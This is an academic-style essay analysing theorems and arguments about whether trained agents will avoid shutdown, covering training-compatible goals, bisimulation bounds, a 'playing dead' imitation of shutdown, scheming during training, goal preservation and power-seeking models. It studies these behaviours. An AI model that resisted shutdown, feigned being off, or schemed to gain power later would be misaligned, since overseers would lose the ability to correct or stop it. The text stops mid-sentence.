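This way of counting makes sense for an agent that cares only about the rewards it receives while running, because many training set-ups stop adding reward when an episode ends. It makes less sense for an agent with a goal about the world. If someone switches off a robot whose goal is a clean kitchen, the kitchen stays clean, and the goal gives the robot no reason to count that result only once.

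If the reward at off repeats, the swap can fail to make shutdown suboptimal. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0.9 at off, 0.85 at A and 0.2 at B, shutdown is optimal. It is still optimal after we swap the rewards of off and A, because shutdown is then worth 7.65 and going to A is worth 7.29. This is the same timing problem that the countdown state solved earlier.

The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. In Turner and colleagues' model, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is optimal. But it can change the optimal policy if the shutdown reward is counted only once, because agents that stay on receive the extra amount many more times. Suppose the rewards at off, A and B are −0.9, −0.6 and −0.2 in some order, with zero at start and hub. The total discounted reward is at least −0.81 for shutting down and at most −1.62 for staying on, so shutdown is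 optimal in all six arrangements.

Negative rewards are common in practice. In the maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents lost 0.1 for every step that didn't reach the goal. Gunter and colleagues describe work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on an optimal agent that receives zero reward at shutdown and negative rewards otherwise. This agent tries to shut down immediately, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

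### What else the proof needs

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't reach any training state from the new situation. It can reach the shutdown state from there, so shutdown can't have come up in training. If the designers had included shutdowns in the kitchen and taught the robot to accept them, its goal would already have to rank being off above some alternatives, and we could no longer freely swap the reward for being off with the rewards for other states.

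The proof also needs the opposite condition, which the paper doesn't state: no action in a training situation can lead to the new one. Suppose the kitchen had a door from bench to start that the robot never used in training, and clean had a reward of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, going to clean is worth 4.5. Going through the door is worth only about 0.73 under the first goal in the table, but about 6.56 under the second, so under the second goal the optimal policy in the kitchen would be to leave. The second goal is therefore not training-compatible under the paper's definition. The theorem holds in cases like CoinRun, where the levels are separate and no action in an ordinary level leads to one with a moved coin. When a training situation does lead to the new one, training rules out some of the goals that would make the new situation attractive.

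Training may not determine how farsighted the agent's goal is, either. The robot would go to clean rather than dirty at any positive discount rate γ, so we can't tell from its behaviour in the kitchen whether γ is high enough for the theorem to apply. Even a farsighted robot has to work out that hub leads to A and B. The proof assumes that it can, because it assumes that the robot acts optimally for its goal even in a place it has never been.

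### Is the learned goal a random draw?

The assumption that rewards are drawn at random is the hardest to defend. Training does not constrain the rewards of unseen states, so under a uniform draw the agent's preferences in a new place would be unrelated to anything it learned. An agent trained to reach a red cross would be as likely to seek out a blue ring, and we could not use its choice in one new maze to predict its choice in the next.

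Brown and Young found something very different, although they weren't testing this assumption. They trained 108 agents to find objects with particular colours and shapes in mazes of 8 × 8 cells. Twelve agents trained on one kind of object, and the rest trained on one kind and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

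Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Agents tended to choose objects that resembled the ones they had trained on, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. A simple model with 57 parameters could predict much of this from the training histories of 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze.

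This is good evidence against a literal uniform draw, at least for these agents. They all used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, with a single training run for each sequence of tasks. None of them could choose to shut down. If other agents generalise in the same way, whether they accept shutdown may depend on what it resembles. They might be more likely to choose an off state that looks like a finished task than one that looks like a failure.

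Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion can hold even if the draw isn't exactly uniform. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown at most w times as likely as each of its n partners. The probability of shutdown is then at most w/(w + n). With n = 99, shutdown goals could be ten times as likely as their partners and the probability would still be under 10 per cent. With n = 2, staying on is no longer guaranteed to be more likely once w reaches 2. We don't know how large w is for real training methods, and it could be enormous if some of the partners are too irregular for a network to learn.

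Designers may also be able to influence the draw by choosing the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the lowest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets in an environment and the most it could have gotten there. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one CoinRun level in a thousand, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. An agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.001 on average, but its regret in the unusual level is 1.

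The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In small grid worlds, a standard method based on average reward produced misgeneralization. Methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret. Training on regret helps only if some training situations distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, but in Krakovna and Kramar's setting, the new states never come up in training.

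### When the situation changes only slightly

Gunter and colleagues start with an environment in which good policies already lead to shutdown. They mark some states as safe, meaning the agent can't leave them once it enters. A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, the reward it earns falls short of the optimal amount by less than ε. They measure safety by the expected stopping time, which is the average number of steps before the agent reaches a safe state.

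Suppose an agent can wait or enter an off state that it never leaves. Waiting gives a reward of 0 per step, being off gives 1 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to shut down immediately, which has a value of 9. A policy that waits with probability q at each step has a value within 1 of the optimum only if q is below 5/9. Every such policy therefore reaches the off state in fewer than 2.25 steps on average.

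To compare environments, Gunter and colleagues use a bisimulation metric. It treats two states as close if their rewards are similar and the same actions lead to similar places:

d(s, s′) = max over actions of c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between where the action leads)

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. The definition is recursive because the last term depends on distances between later states. When an action has several possible results, that term is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution of results into the other. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other. They don't need to have the same number of states, so splitting one state into two almost identical ones makes little difference.

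The theorem assumes an environment where every ε-optimal policy has an expected stopping time of at most N steps. There is then a distance δ such that, in any environment less than δ away from the first, every ε/2-optimal policy has an expected stopping time of at most N + 1 steps. The theorem also requires the safe states in the new environment to be more than √δ away from all its other states. We can make the changes from ε to ε/2 and from N to N + 1 as small as we like by choosing a smaller δ.

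In the waiting example, N can be 3 when ε = 1. If the reward for waiting rises to 0.05, every policy within 0.5 of optimal still stops in fewer than 1.7 steps on average. But a rise to 0.95 is too large for the theorem to cover. Never shutting down is then worth 9.5 and shutting down immediately is worth 9.95, so an agent can wait forever and still be within 0.5 of optimal. Gunter and colleagues warn that δ may be extremely small in practice, and that the metric takes a lot of computation in large environments.

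Their definition of safety is also weak, because an agent can resist shutdown for a long time and still satisfy it. For example, if every action in an environment has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to shutdown, any agent will shut down after at most a million steps on average, whatever it does.

### Playing dead

The condition that safe states must be well separated from the rest rules out what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". In their counterexample, shutdown gives zero reward, and every action that used to lead there now leads to an imitation of it. The imitation is almost indistinguishable from shutdown in the metric, but one action there gives a tiny reward δ and lets the agent escape with probability δ. If δ = 0.001, an agent that keeps choosing this action stays in the imitation for about 1,000 steps on average before returning to activity.

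The new environment can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet the agent never reaches real shutdown. Gunter and colleagues see this as deceptive behaviour and compare it with digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments. But no policy could reach real shutdown in this environment, because Gunter and colleagues redirected every route to it. The agent only decides whether to try to escape, so the example illustrates a faulty off switch at least as much as deception.

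Now suppose the agent can choose between the real off state and the imitation, and that returning to activity is worth 5. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the imitation is worth about 0.05 and real shutdown is worth 0, so an optimal agent chooses the imitation. Someone who watched it for a few hundred steps would probably see no difference between the imitation and real shutdown.

### The language-model version

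Gunter and colleagues have a second theorem, for a fixed policy, that requires neither a goal nor near-optimal behaviour. They apply it to a language model. The states are the model's internal numerical representations of its input, together with facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that it can produce. Safety is the probability that the system eventually reaches a safe state.

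They prove that a small enough change cannot cause a sudden large drop in this probability. It can cause a sudden rise. If a system never shuts down, adding even a tiny chance of shutdown at every step makes it certain to shut down eventually. For small changes, the drop in safety is at most the size of the change multiplied by

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states).

Here λ is close to 1 if the system tends to spend a long time in states from which it could still shut down. With one safe state, the multiplier is 110 when λ = 0.9 and 10,100 when λ = 0.99. In the second case, a change of size 0.00001 could reduce the probability of shutdown by up to about 0.1.

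The size of a change depends on how far the internal representations move, how sharply the model's output responds to that movement, and how many states there are. A realistic model of a conversation has a huge number of states, so the theorem probably covers only tiny movements. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak for practical use. They also expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because a more capable model can better distinguish a test from real use, and its representations of the two will be further apart. Researchers could at least measure that distance.

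### Why the two results are compatible

The theorems give different answers because they differ in how much the goal can change. In their theorem about near-optimal policies, Gunter and colleagues start with a goal that favours shutdown and change it only slightly. Krakovna and Kramar let the rewards of unseen states vary freely and count how many of the resulting goals favour shutdown. Their proof swaps rewards between states, and these swaps are large changes in the bisimulation metric that Gunter and colleagues use. For example, if a swap lowers the off state's reward from 0.9 to 0.05, and the agent keeps collecting that reward, the old and new off states are 0.85 apart.

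The same robot could illustrate both theorems. If its known goal makes it shut down in one kitchen, it will also shut down in a kitchen that is close enough by this measure. In a factory where every state is new, we may have to ask which goal it learned and which actions would best achieve it there. Most real deployments probably have many familiar features and some important new ones, and neither theorem covers that case.

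To apply their theorem, Gunter and colleagues need to know the reward function for which the agent is near-optimal. If an agent trained to collect coins has instead learned to run to the end of the level, a calculation based on the value of coins won't show whether it is safe. The theorem applies if the agent's real goal is known and reliably favours shutdown, whether or not that goal is a good one.

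### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Krakovna and Kramar represent a learned goal as a reward function. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that people often misunderstand what rewards do in training. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes in the robot's network that led to it, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The robot may later discover that the button causes these changes, but its training hasn't given it any particular interest in pressing the button.

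Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects equally for wanting reward and wanting to reach red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people aren't trying to do that.

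This reply is weaker when the reward given in training doesn't always match the task. If the person with the button sometimes presses it for a bin that only looks full, a robot that aims for button presses will earn more reward than one that aims to tidy up. Training would then give the first robot some advantage, although it would still have to discover that making the bin look full can earn a press.

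Krakovna and Kramar accept a large part of Turner's argument. They cite his essay and don't assume that the agent learns the reward function used in training, or that it pursues reward for its own sake. The remaining disagreement is about whether a trained network has a goal that a reward function can describe. Turner thinks of reward as a way of building habits of thought, not as a measure of how good an outcome is, and those habits might not add up to one consistent goal.

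Defenders can reply that although the theorem is about learned goals, it only needs the agent to act as if it had one. An agent can follow an optimal policy for a reward function without representing that function internally. It could even pursue different goals in different situations, as long as the goal behind its choice in the new situation is like a random draw from the set of goals compatible with its training. But one can nearly always find some reward function that fits an agent's behaviour afterwards. To predict behaviour, we need to know which of these functions the agent is likely to follow, and that again depends on the assumption of a random draw.

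Turner relies on instrumental convergence in the essay. He argues that an intelligent robot that cares about putting trash away would avoid pressing its own reward button, because doing so might change its goals and leave the trash where it is. He thinks the same is true of most goals. He objects to treating reward functions as goals, but he still expects agents that have goals to protect those goals.

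Another reply is that some training methods, such as value iteration, produce policies that maximise reward. Turner accepts this but doubts that it applies to agents in the real world. If a drug on the other side of the world had a huge reward, an agent trained by value iteration would eventually go there to take it. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

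The reply is stronger for systems that plan by searching. In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a later post by Turner, a commenter pointed out that tree search directly maximises reward. Go-playing programs like AlphaGo combine this search with a neural network that guides it and learns from its results. Turner agreed with many of the commenter's points. In 2023 he had already added a note to his original essay limiting it to methods like PPO, which directly adjust a network towards actions that earned more reward. Brown and Young used PPO to train their agents.

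These examples support the original theorems about optimal policies more than they support Krakovna and Kramar. If a planner applies its designers' reward function to every state it foresees, including new ones, we don't need to guess which training-compatible goal it learned. But a method that learns only from the states it visits could find the optimal policy for every state in the kitchen and still leave the robot's choice between off and hub undetermined.

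## Does a count of reward functions predict what a real agent will want?

When training leaves a choice undetermined, as it did for the robot facing off and hub, predicting the choice from the count assumes that every member of an orbit is equally likely. On that assumption, the robot will probably choose hub, because most reward functions favour it. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that their talk of voting assumes this equal weighting, and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever their conditions hold.

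But we do know that designers try to write good reward functions. Turner and colleagues warn that this may be hard, and they could well be right, but the count does little to support them. The theorem shows that no orbit mostly favours off, which would matter a lot if designers' mistakes rearranged rewards at random. Known mistakes are more systematic. Thorstad mentions an agent whose designers wanted watered tomatoes but rewarded it for reducing the number of dry plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Whether a mistake like this gives an agent a reason to stay on depends on the details of the task.

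### How much weight would reverse the result?

In the five-state example with average reward, if A and B are equally likely to be best, shutdown is the optimal choice in a majority of cases only when off is the best state more than half the time. Under equal weighting, off is best one third of the time.

Unequal weights work here as they did for training-compatible goals. If each arrangement that favours off is w times as likely as each one that favours A or B, off is best with probability w/(w + 2):

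| w | Probability that off is best |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 38 | 0.95 |

The conclusion reverses if w is above 2, but it gets stronger if w is below 1. A value below 1 is quite plausible, because people mostly want machines to do work, and machines do that work while they are running.

If hub led to n equally likely outcomes instead of two, w would have to exceed n. For a million outcomes, that takes only as much information as the answers to about 20 yes-or-no questions. A designer who deliberately rewards being off, and succeeds in giving the agent that goal, supplies far more.

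One could also weight goals by simplicity, halving a goal's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. Every goal that favours off has n partners that favour hub, each of which is the original goal with two rewards swapped. Describing a partner this way adds about log₂ n bits to specify the swap and some number c of bits for the rest of the instruction. Each partner is then at least 1/(n × 2ᶜ) times as likely as the original, and the n partners together are at least 1/2ᶜ times as likely.

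The n has cancelled out, so the tendency this argument guarantees is no stronger in an environment with more outcomes. If c is 10, goals that favour hub are guaranteed only about 0.1 per cent of the probability, and c may be much larger if the environment takes a long time to describe. Their true share could be far higher, because many goals that require staying on, such as collecting coins, are also simple. But simplicity alone doesn't determine whether goals that favour hub get more of the probability than the rest.

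### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the theorems to show how odd the equal weighting is. He starts with the environment in which an agent can shut down or enter a room on the left or right. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each stand for something harmless inside the machine, such as counting sheep. The agent can get from any dream state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

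If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in each room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland, rather than either room, is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. We can also replace the off state in the five-state example with k dream states. If the agent maximizes average reward and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, a dream state is best with probability k/(k + 2), which is 98 per cent when k = 98.

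Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad finds this answer appealing but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If an agent would treat a huge network of states much as it treats a single off state, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

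Accepting Dreamland does less damage than he suggests. Dreamland attracts agents whose rewards are drawn at random, and nobody is trying to build those. Suppose the designers give a reward of 1 for delivering coffee at A and 0 everywhere else. Most rearrangements of this reward function favour a large Dreamland, but the one the designers chose still sends the agent to A. An agent that preferred counting sheep in Dreamland would not fetch the coffee, and it might not be harmless either. In the model, nothing outside can affect Dreamland. A real Dreamland would run on a computer that somebody could unplug, so an agent that valued what happened there would have a reason to protect the computer.

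If the agent values the dream states alike, the result depends on how alike. Suppose A and B have independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1. The dream states share a single reward drawn in the same way, and each adds a small bonus of its own, drawn at random between 0 and d:

- If d = 0, Dreamland is effectively one option, and it is best one time in three.
- If d = 0.1, the probability stays below 0.44 however many dream states there are.
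- Dreamland can be best more than half the time only if d is above about 0.17.

A count can therefore still work in Dreamland if it includes only differences that the agent cares about. But we then have to explain why the agent's goals would distinguish A from B more sharply than one dream from another. This is easy if A is coffee and B is a cure for malaria. But the explanation comes from what we know about real goals, not from the structure of the environment, so Thorstad is right that the theorem can't provide it.

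### Values the agent doesn't have

Thorstad also argues that we learn little or nothing directly about how a particular agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. In his example, an agent values the eight states of the original environment at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), where the 3 is for shutdown, so it shuts down. Swapping the first and last values gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), which would make it go right. Swapping the first and fourth gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), which would make it go left. Thorstad calls these swaps motivationally inert because the agent acts on the values it actually has.

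The other arrangements would still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad thinks the most natural reading of the worry is that a slightly different design or training environment would have produced an agent that avoids shutdown, so if we train many agents, many of them will avoid it.

He answers with a human example. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He finds it implausible that with different parents, genes and upbringing he could easily have swapped these values, even if a few people do have such values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 doesn't change this. A crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four values, but his chance of turning out a criminal is nowhere near three quarters, and it doesn't go up when we think of more crimes.

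This is a convincing argument against reading the share of an orbit as a probability, but it gives much less reason for confidence about AI. We expect most people not to rob the old lady because we have a lot of experience with people, but we have no such experience with untried training methods. Thorstad acknowledges that the model doesn't represent training, so it can't show how easily the other values could have come about.

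The comparison also makes the choice easier than it might be for an agent facing shutdown. Thorstad has in mind outcomes that grievously harm humanity, which almost any decent values would rule out. But A and B might be a delivered coffee and a tidy office. An agent could have sensible values about coffee, offices and old ladies and still prefer both A and B to being off, and nobody would notice a problem until someone tried to switch it off.

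Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to conclude reliably that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity. He also describes asking OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is good evidence that such models can recognise what people would find monstrous, and so are less likely to take a badly worded instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real power, because an agent can know that something is wrong without giving that knowledge much weight.

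### Why don't neural networks just memorise?

Researchers have disagreed over a similar argument about neural networks. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI system to be a "schemer", which behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, so on this argument we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal. Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise.

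One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network was trained on 992 of the problems. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, only one in 19,999 also gets any particular new problem right. A count of functions therefore predicts that the network will fail on almost every new problem, but the network did generalise to new problems.

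Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fail in this way, scoring almost perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were usually quite close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training somehow avoids such networks. So even when bad solutions vastly outnumber good ones, training can find the good ones if it favours them strongly enough.

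Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three answers:

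- 1/3, if we pick the two ends of the chord at random on the circle;
- 1/2, if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle;
- 1/4, if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

The question has no answer until someone says how to choose the chord. The two-button machine had the same problem, since the result depended on which kind of history we counted.

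Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. Swapping one goal for another makes most sense if an agent stores its goal separately from its general ability to achieve goals, so that the goal can change without affecting the ability. They don't expect training to produce this separation, because training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. In their view, a goal is just a way of describing patterns in what the agent does. Like Turner's doubts about reward, this objection is serious for trained networks but not for planners with an explicit reward function.

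### Simplicity and the biases of training

Some commenters on their essay replied that we should count networks instead of functions. A simple function leaves more of a network's parameters free, so more networks compute it. This count predicts that training will tend to find simple functions, which fits the fact that networks generalise.

One commenter argued that counting and simplicity are therefore equivalent, and that both still point to bad goals. The list of goals like "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than the list that contains only "helpfulness", and leaving a goal to chance takes less information than specifying helpfulness. Another asked what counting adds once we weight everything by simplicity. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be very confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The reply was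 that counting works if we multiply by the relative probabilities. This is correct, but the whole disagreement is then about the weights.

Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. A network that has only memorised its sums gets ordinary new sums wrong, so its designers can find out and change the training. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its final goal is, so good results aren't evidence against scheming. The commenter who made this point accepted that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence of doom if there were no other reasons to think such scheming a realistic possibility.

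If shutdown never comes up in training, then training doesn't settle how an agent will respond to it, even if the agent isn't deceptive. The CoinRun experiments suggest that a few examples may help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to correct the agent that ran to the end of the level. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned to go for the coin. Designers could include some shutdowns in training too, though a more capable agent might learn to tell training shutdowns from real ones.

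Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their example of the adding network can't justify such a low figure, because it only removes one reason to expect scheming. Their positive evidence is the biases of training. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, for instance, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is a plausible reason to lower the estimate, but they don't show by how much.

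In another such exchange, a commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that friendly goals make up a tiny fraction of almost any space of possibilities unless we build very specific information into it. The post's author accepted that a count can be some evidence, but replied that, by the same argument, we should expect clever animals not to have legs. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet selection can produce them quite easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a training process that selects as reliably for AI systems that don't harm people.

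## What do other models of instrumental convergence find?

Philosophers have asked the same question using decision theory instead of reinforcement learning. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are as if drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out what such an agent would choose. He finds three biases in its choices, which he thinks give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating such an agent.

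### Desires as a random draw

Gallow's agent assigns every possible world a number that measures how well that world satisfies the agent's desires. A possible world is a complete history of everything that happens, including what the agent does. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each world is given that action.

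The random draw has to meet three conditions:

- every world has the same expected value;
- a value some distance above that average is as likely as one the same distance below it;
- knowing how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

Gallow proves that, in a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. With three or more actions, though, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the agent favours actions that leave less to chance.

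For example, suppose the agent can press one of three buttons. Red leads to one world for certain, blue leads to one of two equally likely worlds, and green leads to one of four equally likely worlds. No world can result from more than one button. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum.

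| Button | Possible worlds | Gallow's measure | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Blue | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Green | 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

Gallow's illustration has the same three percentages. Green does worst because its expected utility is an average of four values, so it is rarely very high or very low. If green led to a huge number of worlds, its expected utility would nearly always be close to the average, and green would be best only when red and blue were both below average. That happens a quarter of the time, as it did when chance picked one of many off states in the five-state example. Gallow proves that with n actions, each is best with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is a quarter when there are three.

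### Keeping desires and keeping choices

The other two biases appear when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose it will choose between prizes a and b, but can first replace its desires with new ones that prefer a. If it keeps its desires, it can end up in the world "kept and got a" or the world "kept and got b", but if it changes them, it will end up in "changed and got a". Gallow argues that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the values it assigns to the three worlds are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the probability is two thirds.

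He gets the bias towards more choices from a game called Take or Wait. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and an agent that reaches the last one has to take it, taking the first prize is best one time in five, so the agent waits on the first day with a probability of 80 per cent.

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle such a series. A "resolute" agent chooses the best overall plan and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do later and takes that as given. Gallow finds the bias towards more choices in both, though he warns that its size may differ. In Take or Wait the two agents behave alike, because the prize that was best at the start is still best on the day it is offered.

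Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It concerns only the choice of means to goals the agent has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it does not fail to take a required means. A commenter on an online post about the paper called this a debate over words, because the worrying agent is one that wants, in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, something incompatible with human values, whether or not we call that a goal. The timing argument is most convincing when an agent stops caring about something. It is harder to apply to an agent deciding today whether to press a button that will change its goal tomorrow, since the agent still has the old goal when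 it decides. Gallow models this kind of decision.

### Why the biases may not lead to catastrophe

A bias in Gallow's sense can be tiny. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. So even if an agent is somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it may still be unlikely to exterminate humanity.

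It is also unclear which actions the biases favor. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could leave a great deal to chance, because it would depend on how they fought back. An agent that improved its own mind might find its later choices harder to foresee. People might threaten the agent's desires in some ways and help satisfy them in others. Since other agents tend to force decisions on us, a future without them might contain fewer choices.

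Getting more choices can even require an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it can play at most twice, and the value of each possible history is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. There is then about a 64 per cent chance that playing at least once is best, because two of the three plans begin with a round of roulette.

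That figure depends on assuming that the agent is as likely to value an early death as a long life, and that its attitudes to dying in the first and second rounds are independent. If it cared only about whether it lived or died, playing would be best half the time.

### Do similar worlds have similar values?

Gallow posted a draft of the paper online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and several commenters objected to his third condition, arguing that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. He came closest to answering them in a reply to another commenter, who doubted that the model corresponded to reality. Gallow said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to Bostrom, and asked which one he should use instead.

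One of Gallow's critics replied that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that real training produces. Gallow's own view is close to this. Early in the paper, he says it is a fair concern that training might make an agent's desires predictable, but he sets it aside. At the end, he calls for empirical work on what future systems will want.

Another commenter objected that Gallow compares single plans when he should compare first actions. A plan to make a million small changes to the world may be exactly as likely to be the better plan as one particular plan that starts by improving technology and then makes 999,999 large changes. Nearly all the best plans could still start by improving technology. Gallow had already replied to an earlier version of this objection. He said that more plans may begin with a power-seeking action, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he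 had no idea which of these opposing biases would be stronger.

The commenter then proposed a deterministic world in which improving technology makes later changes larger but doesn't add actions. A small version shows that the two objections are connected. An agent starts at 0 on a line and has three turns, on each of which it can move one step left or right. It can instead use its first turn to build a vehicle, which makes its other two moves ten steps each.

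There are eight histories without the vehicle and four with it. If their values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, as in Gallow's model, building the vehicle is best one time in three. But suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up and values nearby places almost equally. Without the vehicle, it always ends within three steps of 0. With the vehicle, it can end at −20, 0 or 20. If the values of these three regions are independent draws, then two times in three the best region can be reached only with the vehicle, so building it is best at least that often.

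The bias towards technology therefore depends on which histories count as nearly the same, as Dreamland did in the last section. Gallow's argument against Bostrom is weaker than it looks for the same reason. He points out that for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue them. But Bostrom only claimed that they are useful in a wide range of situations, and Gallow doesn't model a decision in which technology or resources give the agent more control later.

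### Three strengths of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney drops the assumption that values are independent. His agent moves through a finite decision tree made up of choices and chance events, which ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. He requires only that a random utility function:

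- is as likely as any rearrangement of its values among the outcomes;
- could turn out to be close to any assignment of values from 0 to 1;
- has no chance of valuing every outcome equally.

Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the one that ranks higher by that goal as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions.

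He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and compares the ranges in four ways:

| The more powerful position's lotteries | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| include all the other position's lotteries and more | more than half the time |
| surround the other position's lotteries on every side | always |
| include a rearranged copy of the other position's lotteries and more | at least half the time |
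| surround such a copy on every side | more than half the time |

To see what "surround" means, suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50 per cent probability, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. If it could instead give any one of them 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others, it would do better whichever outcome it wanted most.

Gallow had anticipated results like this. He writes that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

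Tarsney also uses these results to support some of Bostrom's examples. An agent that dies can no longer affect which lottery it gets. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving makes available every lottery that dying does. Free information is similar, because the agent can always ignore it. But almost every real choice closes off some possibilities, and Tarsney acknowledges that a real agent's options will rarely if ever stand in either of the first two relations.

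### Two kinds of power that can't be ranked

A single scale of power that could rank any two positions would be much more useful, but Tarsney proves that no such scale can predict what random agents prefer, even in the weakest sense, without more information about their goals. The proof compares the power to prevent a single outcome with the power to promote one.

Suppose there are three outcomes. With a veto, the agent can rule out one of them, and the other two are then equally likely. With a push, it can raise one outcome to 60 per cent and leave the others at 20 per cent each. Set the agent's utility at 1 for its best outcome, 0 for its worst and m for the one in between. The best it can do is then:

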